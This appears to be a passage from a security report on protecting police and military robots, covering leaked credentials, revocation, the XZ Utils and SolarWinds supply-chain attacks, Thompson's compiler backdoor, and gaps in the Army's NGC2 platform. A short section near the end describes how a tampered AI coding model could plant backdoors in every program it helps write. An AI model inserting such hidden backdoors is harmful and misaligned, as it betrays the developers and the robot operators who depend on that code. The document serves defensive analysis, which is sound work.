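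The repository went offline soon after CISA heard about it, but the Amazon keys kept working for another 48 hours. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that another researcher, Dylan Ayrey, found on 20 May that a leaked private key still gave full access to the agency's code repositories. Ayrey said an attacker could have used it to read the source code and hijack the automated system that builds CISA's software. CISA cancelled that key after Krebs passed on the warning, but was still replacing others more than a week after it first heard of the leak. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to CISA that they could not "fathom any compelling reason" for switching off GitHub's protection.

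In its own review, CISA said it had no plan for a leak through GitHub or a cloud service and had to write one during the emergency. Replacing keys took longer than expected because its systems were complex and connected to those of many partners. The agency revoked the contractor's access, restricted uploads to public repositories, and replaced every credential in the environments the contractor had administered, including those that had not leaked.

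CISA also concluded from its logs that the leaked credentials "were not used outside of CISA's environments" and that no mission data was exposed. The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with Caturegli's account of testing whether the Amazon keys worked, unless CISA was excluding researchers or meant that nobody used the keys against other organisations. CISA still had better evidence than Microsoft, which lacked the logs to trace its stolen key. But CISA's logs would not normally show who had downloaded files from a contractor's personal GitHub account. Ayrey said criminals watch GitHub's public feed of changes for this kind of mistake.

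Adam Boileau, a co-host of the security podcast Risky Business, argued that no technical control can stop someone from putting work files in a personal account. CISA's new upload limits should make this harder to do from the agency's own computers. A robot manufacturer faces the same problem when an engineer wants to finish a job at home. It can reduce the damage by making anything the engineer copies stop working quickly.

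### Stolen and shared police logins

Flock Safety runs the largest network of surveillance cameras in the United States. The cameras record passing licence plates, and more than 5,000 police departments reportedly use them. On 3 November 2025 two Democratic members of Congress, Wyden and Krishnamoorthi (2025), asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company because it did not require police to use multi-factor login. Flock had confirmed to Congress in October that multi-factor login was optional. The company said that about 3% of its law enforcement customers did not use it.

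Congressional staff searched data from the security company Hudson Rock and found stolen passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts. The passwords came from infostealers, malicious programs that collect logins from infected computers. 404 Media's *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections* also reports finding Flock credentials in such data. The letter does not say how many of the 35 accounts belonged to police, or give an example of a thief using one to search for a car.

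The evidence of password sharing is stronger. A Drug Enforcement Administration officer ran searches using the login of a detective in Palos Heights, Illinois. According to public records cited in the letter, the detective confirmed that members of a drug task force commonly used his account. An internal police memo from July 2025 shows that the department turned on multi-factor login only after a reporter discovered the sharing.

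Wyden and Krishnamoorthi argue that mandatory multi-factor login would have made the detective approve each login from a new computer. That would have discouraged login sharing but not prevented it, because a willing detective could have approved a colleague's request. If officers shared a robot login, no one could tell from the log who was driving. The CIA's shared administrator passwords created the same problem.

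How much a police account can access may also depend little on the size of the department. About 75% of Flock's police customers had joined a scheme that lets them search one another's data, so someone with a login from a small town could track a car across the country. Police forces that lend each other robots could create the same problem if they give every operator permanent access to the shared fleet.

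### What a thief could do with each robot credential

A theft can endanger one robot or thousands, depending on what the thief takes. The table assumes that the manufacturer has separated the roles properly. It lists two signing keys because the key that signs logins, like the one stolen from Microsoft, should not also sign software.

| Stolen item | What the thief could do | Robots at risk | What the thief would still need |
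|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's login | Watch the video, steer, and use any tool or weapon the operator controls | Those the operator may drive | A connection to the robot or its control server |
| Fleet administrator's account | Create operators, lock out the real ones, and choose which approved software each robot runs | One force's whole fleet | The update-signing key, to install altered software |
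| Login-signing key | Pose as any operator or administrator | All that accept its logins | A connection to the robots or their server |
| Update-signing key | Make altered software that passes secure boot | All that trust the key, possibly in many countries | Access to the update server or to each robot |

An operator's login is probably the easiest to steal, because many officers have one and use it under pressure. Its theft may also be the quickest to notice, since the real operator can see the robot moving. Altered software is more dangerous because it can run normally for months and then carry out an attack on a chosen day.

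An attacker who controls the manufacturer's build system may not need to steal the update-signing key. Caturegli warned that the CISA leak included access to a store of software packages, where an intruder could add a backdoor that CISA would build into its own programs. A robot manufacturer tricked this way would sign the altered software itself.

### Keeping keys in hardware

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant computer built to hold keys. The manufacturer generates the signing key inside the module and configures it so that the key never leaves in readable form.

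To approve an update, the build server sends the module a fingerprint of the software. The module checks that the request comes from an authorised user, calculates the signature and sends it back. An intruder on the build server might request signatures until someone notices, but could not take the key and use it elsewhere for years. The module can also record every request and require approval from more than one person.

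The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends isolated storage of this kind, but accepts that traditional modules may not be able to handle the largest cloud services. A robot fleet is much smaller. If 1,000 robots each need a new login token every ten minutes, the module has to sign fewer than two tokens a second. Software updates need signing even less often, so there is little excuse for leaving the key that signs them on an ordinary computer.

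The chip that holds each robot's private key should also resist tampering, because an enemy who captures the robot has plenty of time to take it apart.

### Phishing-resistant login and short-lived credentials

Phishing means tricking people into giving up their login, usually through a fake website. A code sent by text message is weak protection, because an officer who types a password into a fake site will probably type the code there too. A physical security key avoids this problem:

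1. When the officer registers, the security key creates a key pair for that website and gives the site only the public key.
2. At each login, the site sends a random number, called a challenge.
3. The officer touches the security key, which signs the challenge together with the address of the site the browser is really visiting.
4. The site checks the signature and the address. A signature made on a fake site contains the wrong address, so the thief cannot use it on the real one.

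An officer can still lend someone the security key, but then has to do without it. The key also protects only the login itself. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's computer before Microsoft bought the engineer's company in 2020. In 2021 the group captured one of the engineer's login tokens and used it to enter Microsoft's network. The intruders never logged in to carry out the 2023 forgeries, so no form of login would have stopped those either.

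Tokens should therefore expire quickly. If a robot accepts an operator's token for ten minutes, a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for five minutes on average. The tablet requests a new token in the background, so the officer doesn't have to log in again. If the passwords and keys in the CISA repository had expired this quickly, nearly all of them would have been useless by the time Valadon saw them. The robot also needs a reliable clock, because an attacker who could turn it back might be able to reuse an expired token.

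The manufacturer can also bind a token to one tablet. The tablet signs each command with a private key stored in its own chip, and the robot rejects the token if that signature is missing, so a copied token fails on any other device. The board also describes a check that Google uses where it can, in which the login server records every token it issues and a service accepts only recorded tokens. This would have exposed Storm-0558's forgeries at once, but it works only while the service can check the record.

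### Rotation and revocation

Short-lived tokens do not help if a thief has the login-signing key, because the thief can write new ones. The signing keys themselves need regular replacement, known as rotation. For an update-signing key it might go like this:

1. The hardware module generates a new key pair.
2. The manufacturer sends the new public key to every robot, in a message signed with a key the robots already trust.
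3. It signs the current software again with the new key and waits for each robot to install the new signature.
4. It tells the robots to stop trusting the old key, and checks that they have done so.

If the manufacturer skips step 3, secure boot may reject the robot's existing software after step 4 and prevent the robot from starting. If it skips step 4, rotation achieves very little. Microsoft's 2016 key was no longer supposed to sign new tokens, but Microsoft's services still accepted tokens signed with it. With monthly rotation, a key stolen on a random day would work for about two weeks on average. The board gives monthly rotation as an example and wants the process automated, which should also reduce the risk of an outage like the one that led Microsoft to stop rotating keys.

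Revoking a key means cancelling it before it expires, usually because someone may have stolen it. The cancellation has to reach every system that trusts the key. Microsoft also had to clear login data stored in other systems, because those systems would otherwise have kept accepting credentials derived from the stolen key. Afterwards, only the intruders had any reason to use the key, so their failed attempts helped Microsoft trace them. Robots could also report attempts to use a revoked key to help trace intruders.

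A force should rehearse revoking keys and time it, since even CISA took two days to revoke its most urgent ones. If all the robots share one key, as some of Unitree's did, revoking it cuts off the whole fleet. The power to revoke keys also needs protection, because a thief with an administrator's account could use it to lock out every genuine operator during a raid.

### Revoking a key while a robot is out of contact

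A robot in a tunnel, or under heavy jamming, cannot receive a revocation order. It will continue to accept the stolen credential until it regains contact or the credential expires. If *c* is the time from the order until the next contact and *r* is the credential's remaining life, the danger lasts for

*w* = min(*c*, *r*).

Suppose a robot leaves on a 17-hour route, as long as the one Ukrainian vehicles drove in August 2026, and has no contact with its base on the way. It carries a permit to obey a particular tablet for 24 hours. One hour after departure, the force learns that someone has copied the tablet's credentials and revokes them. The permit is valid for another 23 hours, but the robot will receive the revocation when it regains contact in 16 hours, so the thief has 16 hours to use the credentials. A two-hour permit would leave the thief one hour, but the real operator would also lose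 control of the robot two hours into the route.

The thief has to reach the robot while its owner cannot, which is difficult but possible. A nearby enemy could jam the robot's long-range link to the base and send it commands over a short-range radio.

No single expiry time solves this. A permit has to last as long as the robot's longest planned period without contact, and a thief may be able to use a stolen permit for nearly all of that time. Stopping the robot when its permit expires is safe in an empty warehouse, but not if it is carrying a wounded soldier or if an enemy is jamming it to make it stop.

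The force can set different time limits for different functions. Permission to drive home might last for the whole mission, while permission to fire might expire after a few minutes without contact. The robot could also reject all new software and new operators until it returns to base. It seldom needs either during a mission, and rejecting them would make a stolen update-signing key useless against it until then.

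A revocation order can also reach a robot without a network. The force signs a numbered list of cancelled credentials, and a drone, another robot or a soldier with a tablet carries it to within radio range. The robot checks the signature, so it doesn't need to trust the messenger, and it rejects any list with a lower number than the one it already has. The key that signs these lists should stay offline at headquarters, apart from the keys in daily use. Otherwise, whoever stole the credentials might also be able to forge the list.

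Revocation is easier when an enemy has captured a robot, because the force does not have to reach the missing robot. As soon as the force suspects a capture, it can tell the control server and the other robots to stop trusting that robot's key. If the force later recovers the robot, a technician can inspect it and give it a new key.

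## XZ Utils and Russian drone firmware: tampering before installation

The CISA leak could have let an intruder add a backdoor to software packages before the agency built them into its own programs. In 2024 an attacker nearly planted a backdoor this way in Linux, the operating system that many servers and robots run. The attacker used XZ Utils, a small component that one volunteer maintained.

### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

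XZ Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), it was used by nearly 30,000 software packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had worked on it since 2005 and maintained it unpaid.

On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement, and more followed. From April 2022 two other correspondents, "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens", complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over to someone new. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was a hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) concludes that the complainers were probably fakes, since many of their addresses appeared nowhere else online. The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the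 code directly and in March 2023 built a release.

Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined the project's history and found that Jia Tan had worked mostly on documentation and translations. Such work attracts little scrutiny but makes a contributor look reliable. Only eight of Jia Tan's changes were malicious, all made in 2024. Jia Tan seems to have spent two years earning trust in order to abuse it, whereas Snowden and Williams already held trusted jobs when they began copying files.

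### The release package and the half-second delay

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added files to the public code that looked like sample test data but contained a backdoor. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day and version 5.6.1 on 9 March. The backdoor affected SSH, a standard program for logging in to a Linux computer remotely, which a technician might use to service a robot. Anyone with the attacker's private key could run commands on an affected computer without logging in.

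Reading the public code would not have revealed the whole attack. Anyone can inspect that code on GitHub, but many Linux distributors build their programs from a separate release package prepared by the maintainer. The two often differ legitimately because maintainers add finished manuals and set-up scripts that make building easier. Jia Tan's package included an altered set-up script that activated the backdoor. This script was missing from the public code, so anyone who built XZ from the public code got a clean program. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) examined about 61 Debian packages on which popular server software depends. Only ten came directly from the copy that the hosting site generates automatically from the public code.

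The attacker may have been in a hurry because, in late February, another developer proposed an unrelated cleanup of Linux that would have cut the connection between XZ and SSH. In early March a memory-checking tool began reporting errors in the new version, and Jia Tan published a misleading explanation and a repaired backdoor. Jia Tan and some newly created accounts also urged distributors to adopt the release.

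Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time. On his machine a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ, warned the distributors privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day. Freund (2024) wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the tampered versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

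The XZ Utils backdoor worked only on x86-64 processors, the usual kind in PCs, so it would not have affected robots with ARM chips. But a login delay like the one that exposed it might go unnoticed for longer on a robot, because a technician logging in over a weak radio link would probably blame the link.

### The attack on the "1001" servers

A case from the war in Ukraine involved military drones directly, although the attackers apparently did not alter any firmware. "1001" is modified firmware that Russian volunteers make for drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI. It removes limits on height and distance, hides the drone from some detectors and helps it cope with false GPS signals. The volunteers distribute it through service centres, of which there were more than 400 by August 2024, and do not let people download it. The centres install it from special laptops called terminals, which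 receive new versions from the group's servers.

In July 2025 the group announced on Telegram that intruders had broken into its servers, displayed false messages on the terminals and then disabled the system, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The group called the risk of a backdoor in the firmware "extremely low". Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* says the group then checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and reported no changes. As a precaution, the group told the centres to stop using their terminals.

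These facts all come from the victims. The group had little reason to invent an embarrassing breach, but it had an obvious reason to reassure soldiers that their drones were safe. Its check would have missed a change made more than a week earlier. Neither account mentions an outside examination of the firmware or anyone taking control of a drone. The terminals only install firmware, so switching them off would not have grounded drones that already had it.

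The attack interrupted the supply of modified drones. The group claimed to have converted 200,000 by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May, or roughly 560 a day in that period. At this rate, a week's stoppage would have delayed about 3,900 drones. However, some analysts doubt the group's totals, and troops could use other modified firmware. The attack disabled the systems only briefly, according to an article in The Record later that month.

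Nobody had claimed responsibility when Shakirov wrote, but he thought Ukrainian intelligence was a reasonable guess. According to Kyiv Post, Ukraine's military intelligence had made a much bolder claim about an earlier attack on Russian drone software, saying that Russian forces lost access to their drones. Both sides have reason to misreport the damage, since attackers may want to exaggerate it and victims may want to play it down.

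The group had to stop work even though its firmware was apparently intact, because an intruder who could put a message on every terminal might have put other things there too. If someone breached a police force's update server, the force would have the same doubt about every robot that had recently contacted it.

### SolarWinds and Thompson's compiler

A compiler is a program that translates source code into a binary, the machine code a robot runs. A tamperer can attack this translation without changing the source code.

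Intruders put a backdoor in network-monitoring software made by SolarWinds, an American company, and used by many US government departments. They installed a program on the company's build computer that waited for the compiler to start and then rewrote one source file, as Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*. The code in the company's repository stayed clean, so no review of it could have found the backdoor. SolarWinds signed the compiled software and sent it to customers. The attack was discovered in December 2020.

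An investigator could at least find the intruders' program on that computer. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack in which the compiler itself is the hiding place. Compilers are often written in the language they translate, so developers use an old version to build the next one. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, took advantage of this:

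1. He changed a compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password.
2. He made another change, so that whenever the compiler compiled its own source code, it put both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this source code once and installed the result as the official compiler.
4. He removed both changes from the source code.

Anyone who recompiled the clean source with the installed compiler still got a compiler with both changes. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, his employer, and the group never detected it. A mathematical proof about a robot's source code would not prevent this attack, because such a compiler could alter the proven program.

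### Wheeler's diverse double-compiling

Thompson's attack relies on there being only one compiler. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test that uses the suspect compiler *A*, its source code *s*, and a second, unrelated compiler *T*.

1. Compile *s* with *A*. The result should be identical to *A*. If it is not, the compiler's output varies for some reason, and the tester has to remove the cause before going on.
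2. Compile *s* with *T* to make a new compiler, *B*. Its binary will differ from *A*, because *T* translates in its own way, but it should do the same job.
3. Compile *s* with *B* to make *C*.
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* has no hidden backdoor, *A* and *B* behave identically, so they compile the same source code into the same binary and *C* matches *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's backdoor, *C* will lack it, because *A* was not used to make *B* or *C*, so it will not match *A*. *T* may be slow or even malicious, as long as it does not contain the same backdoor targeting *A*. A match shows only that *A* corresponds to its source code, which could itself contain a backdoor.

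Wheeler demonstrated the test on tcc, a small compiler. A trusted organisation could also run it on a commercial compiler without publishing the source code, so a defence laboratory could run it for a robot manufacturer that wants to keep its tools secret.

Malka and colleagues showed in 2026 that testing the compiler is not enough. They tampered with strip, a tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs, in the starter set that developers use to build NixOS, a version of Linux. Each infected copy of strip infected the next, although the source code was clean. No functional test failed, and the infection reached all but one of the 3,791 command-line programs they ran. The exception was the Firefox browser, whose build skips strip.

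A tester who replaced only the compiler would use the tampered `strip` on both sides of the comparison and see no difference. Wheeler had allowed for this by suggesting that *A* could stand for every tool on the computer, including the operating system. Rebuilding them all on an unrelated system should expose the tampering, but it takes far more work. The developers of Guix, another Linux version, have instead cut their starter set to a few hundred bytes and build everything else from readable code.

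### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who uses the same source code, tools and instructions gets exactly the same binary. Independent builders can then compare their binaries, as Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021) propose in *Reproducible Builds*. A difference may mean that someone tampered with one of the computers used for the builds.

Most differences between a distributed binary and its rebuild have innocent causes. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, counted 422 documented differences, 30% of which involved dates and times that the build had written into the binary. They set up their own rebuilder on a refurbished PC, found the cause of a mismatch in fwupd, a program that updates device firmware, and submitted a correction. They also warned that there are too few independent rebuilders.

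In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* announced that the project now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce. More than 98% already passed, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. Police forces could demand the same of a robot's software, but an independent rebuilder would need the manufacturer's source code, probably under a confidentiality agreement.

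Reproducible builds alone would have missed the XZ backdoor, because everyone who built from Jia Tan's release package would have got the same tampered program. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) suggests building once from the release package and once from the public code, then comparing the binaries. Comparing the source files directly would raise too many false alarms, because the two sets often differ for good reasons. But the XZ tampering took effect only during builds for Debian, Red Hat and similar systems, so a comparison on any other system might have found nothing.

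### Build records, code review and component lists

A signed build record lists who or what carried out each step, with fingerprints of the files that went in and came out. A checker can then confirm that each step started with the files the previous one produced. If distributors had required such records for XZ, they would have seen that the altered script came from no recorded step. However, the record is reliable only if the computer that writes it is secure. Intruders who control the build computer, as at SolarWinds, may be able to make it record the clean source file instead of the altered one.

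Two-person code review applies the two-person rule to every code change. GitHub can enforce this, but it would have had several weaknesses at XZ. The test files were not readable code, and the altered script never entered the public repository. One attacker could also have posed as both people. "Hans Jansen", probably another invented identity, contributed a change that the backdoor relied on, and Jia Tan merged it. Google's testing service then accepted Jia Tan's request to switch off a related check, partly because Jia Tan was a registered XZ maintainer.

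A company knows who its developers are, so an outsider would find it harder to pose as two of them. Participants at a July 2025 government meeting on software supply chains also stressed that it is important to know who develops software, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026). But knowing who someone is does not guarantee their loyalty. Trenchant knew who Peter Williams was, and Lins and colleagues point out that someone can bribe or blackmail a developer with a verified identity.

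*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) considers what would happen if a tampered release like XZ's reached robots. Checking the signature at installation would not help, since Jia Tan's key was genuine. The paper suggests requiring approval from two of three separate parties: the maintainer, the distributor and an independent auditor. The attacker would then have to steal a second key or get the tampering past an inspection.

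A component list, often called a software bill of materials, records the name and version number of everything in a product. It cannot reveal tampering in advance, but once Freund published his warning, a force with a list for each robot could have searched for XZ versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 within minutes.

The table compares these defences. Its last column covers a hypothetical case in which the intruders also replaced the "1001" firmware, which the developers say did not happen.

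| Defence | XZ Utils | SolarWinds | Thompson's compiler | Replaced "1001" firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse double-compiling | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Reproducible build | Missed, unless someone also built from the public code | Caught, if the rebuilder had the source code | Missed, if every rebuilder used the same compiler | Caught, if someone rebuilt it elsewhere |
| Signed build record | Caught, if distributors required one | Missed, if the intruders controlled the recording | Missed | Caught, if terminals checked the record |
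| Two-person code review | Probably missed | Missed | Missed, once the source was clean | Missed |
| Component list | Finds affected machines afterwards | Finds affected customers afterwards | Helps only if it names the compiler | Helps only if it includes fingerprints |

None of these measures would have prevented the intrusion into the "1001" servers or kept the service running. But a fingerprint of each genuine release, stored elsewhere, would have let the developers check every terminal and drone against it.

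### The supply chain of common robot software

Many robot manufacturers build on ROS 2, a free framework that passes messages between a robot's sensors, motors and planning software. *Securing Swarms* (2025) predicts that it could become very common in military systems. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) surveyed 5,322 ROS-related code repositories, which had 3,636 different owners. Only 76 of the repositories were marked as official. The study also counted 74.7 million downloads of 4,429 ready-made software bundles. About 90% of the downloads were of bundles from well-known publishers, and the other 7.6 million were of roughly 4,400 lesser-known bundles.

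The study does not claim that any of these are malicious. It suggests that many small projects are like XZ, where an overworked owner might welcome help from a stranger. Downloads are concentrated among a few well-known publishers, which are easier to audit than thousands of small ones, but tampering at one of them would reach far more robots.

ROS 2 has optional security features, but Sabouri reports that they are so awkward to set up that teams often leave them out. Sabouri mentions a 2025 demonstration of a supply chain attack on the security tools. Even when the features work, they mainly control which programs may exchange messages, so a tampered component with permission to steer the robot would keep that permission.

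Drones also share software, including the open-source autopilots PX4 and ArduPilot, which keep a drone stable and follow its route. Their licences give buyers different chances to check for tampering. A company that sells a drone with a modified ArduPilot has to offer the buyer the source code of that version, so a police force could rebuild it and compare the result with the software on the drone. PX4's licence lets a company keep its changes private, so a force that wants to check them would have to negotiate access before it buys.

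Robots also contain drivers, firmware and pretrained AI models from outside suppliers, as *From bits to atoms* (2026) points out. A component list should include the AI models, although a model's name and fingerprint cannot show whether someone tampered with its training data.

### Code written and reviewed by AI

Jia Tan needed more than two years of steady work to build a false reputation, and may have used automatic translation for some of it. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could make this much easier. One attacker might then pose as a helpful newcomer in hundreds of robot software projects at once. Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated contributions to the tool that produced them, so that nobody earns trust for a machine's work.

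*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes a library of components that several people have reviewed and testers have run in isolation. Such a library would suit parts that seldom change, such as a robot's emergency stop. It would be harder to sustain for code that AI rewrites every day, because people cannot read code as fast as AI can produce it.

AI reviewers could take on much of that reading. Collin was short of time, and an AI reviewer could have compared every XZ release package with the public code and flagged the additional script. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, a weakness in the model may affect both jobs. Wheeler's reason for using an unrelated compiler is also a reason to use a reviewer from a different AI developer. This check is weaker than Wheeler's because uncompromised compilers can produce identical files, while reviewers may disagree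 even if neither is compromised.

Like Thompson's compiler, a tampered AI coding model could add a backdoor to every program it helped to write. However, it would add the backdoor to the source code, where a reviewer has a chance of finding it. Robot manufacturers could record which model wrote each change, so that if a model later proves to be compromised, they will know which code to check first.

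## The US Army's NGC2 platform: access control and logging

Even if a robot's software is genuine, someone has to decide who may use it and which other programs it may exchange data with. This is harder when many companies' software shares one network, as in the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a battlefield platform whose uses include drone operations. In 2025 an internal memo warned that an early version of NGC2 let any user open everything and kept no record of what users did.

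### What NGC2 connects and who builds it

NGC2 links soldiers, vehicles, sensors, weapons and commanders. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes four layers: radios and satellite links that carry the data, servers and cloud computers that store it, a shared data layer that supplies the applications, and the applications themselves, which soldiers use on tablets and in command posts. NGC2 also helps to aim weapons. Anduril, the main contractor, says crews using the system in a Colorado exercise fired 26 live howitzer missions.

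Anduril, which makes drones and battlefield software, won a $100 million contract in July 2025 to prototype NGC2 with partners including Microsoft and the data company Palantir. Lockheed Martin developed a second version. In June 2026 the Army put Anduril in charge of a common data layer, working with Palantir and a smaller company, Raft, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

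The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal year 2032. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Anduril received a further contract on 30 September, worth up to $1.8 billion, and that nine companies will share $93.6 million in a year to build applications.

### The memo of 5 September 2025

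Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo less than two months after the prototype award. The news site Breaking Defense obtained it and published the story on 1 October. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, quotes the memo's main conclusion that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary might gain "persistent undetectable access".

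A hypothetical supply sergeant called Reed, who has an NGC2 account to request fuel and ammunition for one battalion, illustrates what each gap meant.

Chiulli's first finding was that any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance or task. Reed needs to see stock levels and delivery routes, but a disloyal Reed, or a thief with Reed's login, could also have read classified intelligence and other units' plans. An ordinary account would have been enough for this, whereas Snowden used an administrator's privileges to search his colleagues' drives.

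The published excerpts do not mention drones. If the drone software accepted commands from anyone who could open it, Reed might have been able to steer a drone as well as see its location. If the software had its own login, the danger was limited to leaked information, such as launch sites and planned routes.

The second finding was that the platform did not log users' actions. If Reed had copied a list of drone launch sites, investigators could not have used the platform's records to find out who took it. If a thief had used Reed's account, Reed would have had no record to help prove it. The CIA's development network had a similar gap when its hacking tools were stolen. Without logs, the Army also could not have set up an alarm like the one that caught Storm-0558.

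The third finding was that the platform hosted applications from other companies without an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three more each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment to determine which were dangerous. Automated scanners often flag code that an attacker cannot reach, so many of these vulnerabilities may not have been exploitable.

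With a flaw of this kind, a thief might not need Reed's password. The thief could attack a badly written fuel-planning application and use whatever access the application had. An insider at the company that made it could also have added a backdoor before delivery, and the Army would have had little chance of finding it.

Each gap made the others worse. Broad access meant that one weak application could expose the whole platform, and without logs an intruder could stay undetected for months. In *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli's explanation that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

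### What Anduril, Palantir and the Army replied

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. A Palantir spokesperson said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Stone that developers had fixed many of the problems within weeks or days. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

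Garciga's account supports much of Anduril's. His office is responsible for the Army's information systems, so he is not neutral, but he had access to the findings and admitted that the work was unfinished. The headline of Collins (2025), *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, was therefore overstated. No published retest lets outsiders check whether the fixes worked.

Palantir's statement is harder to assess because the published excerpts do not identify the faulty applications or the company whose software caused the access problem. The statement could be true without contradicting the memo, since sound products can become insecure when someone connects them badly or gives every user the same permissions.

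A developer may be able to repair a coding mistake in a day and switch on logging in a week. Restricting access takes longer, because someone has to decide what each job in a division needs access to. Garciga's "weeks and days" is therefore more believable for coding mistakes and logging than for access restrictions.

Garciga added that the Army might soon give Palantir's cloud service a "continuous authority to operate", which would let Palantir release updates more quickly. Faster updates should shorten the time a known flaw stays unpatched. They would also leave less time to catch a bad update before it reaches soldiers, so the automatic checks have to be good.

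### Scanning and quarantine in 2026

By summer 2026 NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernising command and control, said each application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it. Security teams keep scanning the applications afterwards. Army leaders said they had excluded vendors that could not meet the security requirements. If the Army applies these rules consistently, they address the third finding.

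During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel, who described the incident to Axios, did not say what they found. The incident suggests that the platform now monitors its applications, but the gap in the second finding was that it did not record what each user read, copied or ordered.

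Automatic quarantine is risky when the application controls a robot, because a false alarm could cut off the operator in the middle of a mission. An enemy might also trigger a false alarm deliberately. A safer design would move control to a second, simpler program before isolating the first, and the crew would have to practise the handover.

### What later tests and audits covered

GAO's report of August 2026 is the best independent account so far, but it covers schedule and cost and does not assess whether the Army closed the gaps in the memo. It summarises an Army evaluation of an exercise held in January and February 2026, about five months after the memo. The Army's testers found progress in all four layers and judged the radio and satellite links resilient, though the exercise had not stressed them fully. They left important security work for later events: a review of system vulnerabilities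 and tests with degraded connections.

Some of this testing has probably happened since. In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 under simulated cyber and electromagnetic attacks, and Army Cyber Command has assessed the platform's defences alongside the tests. The U.S. Army's announcement does not say which attacks succeeded. Department of War guidance requires cyber testing even for prototypes, so the Army may have detailed results that it keeps secret. It could safely publish the number of security problems found and the share it has resolved.

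The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), did not include NGC2 among the Army programmes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The omission is not surprising, because the report covers the year to September 2025, when the prototype was only a few months old. Whether NGC2 appears in the next edition will be more informative.

In 2024 testers attacked the Army's older command-post software from nearby and from outside. In *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)*, DOT&E judged that the software could survive cyberattacks when trained Army defenders worked with it. No comparable public assessment exists for NGC2. A police force buying a platform to run its drones and robots could ask for one before it pays in full. In December 2025 Congress was considering a similar condition for NGC2, withholding half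 the development money until it had enough proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025).

### Role-based access

The usual remedy for the first finding is role-based access, in which each job has a set of permissions and people receive them when assigned to that job. This makes least privilege practical in a large organisation. In a division with 10,000 users and 40 applications, deciding each person's access separately would take 400,000 decisions. Using 30 roles would take 1,200 decisions about access and 10,000 assignments. If Reed moves from supply to intelligence, changing one assignment removes the old access and grants the new.

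A military platform has to check clearance as well. A user *u* should be able to open a document *d* only if

*C*(*u*) ≥ *S*(*d*) and *R*(*u*) ∈ *A*(*d*),

where *C* is the user's clearance, *S* is the document's secrecy level, *R* is the user's role and *A* is the set of roles that need the document. The memo found that NGC2 enforced neither condition. Control of a robot needs a third: that the user is on the crew assigned to that robot at that time. Without it, every drone operator in the division could fly every drone.

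Strict access roles can fail when soldiers are killed or wounded. If a drone's operator is hit, the soldier beside them may know how to fly it but lack the required role, and the administrator who could assign it may be unreachable. The unit could name substitutes for each robot before the mission and let any of them take over by pressing an emergency button, which alerts the commander and records the change. A substitute could misuse the button, but only to take over robots they had been named for.

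### Zero trust

Many older networks check people when they connect and then largely trust them. Zero trust means checking every request, wherever it comes from. DOT&E describes it as a model meant to work "even if networks or devices are breached by an adversary". When Reed asks for a delivery route, the process might run as follows:

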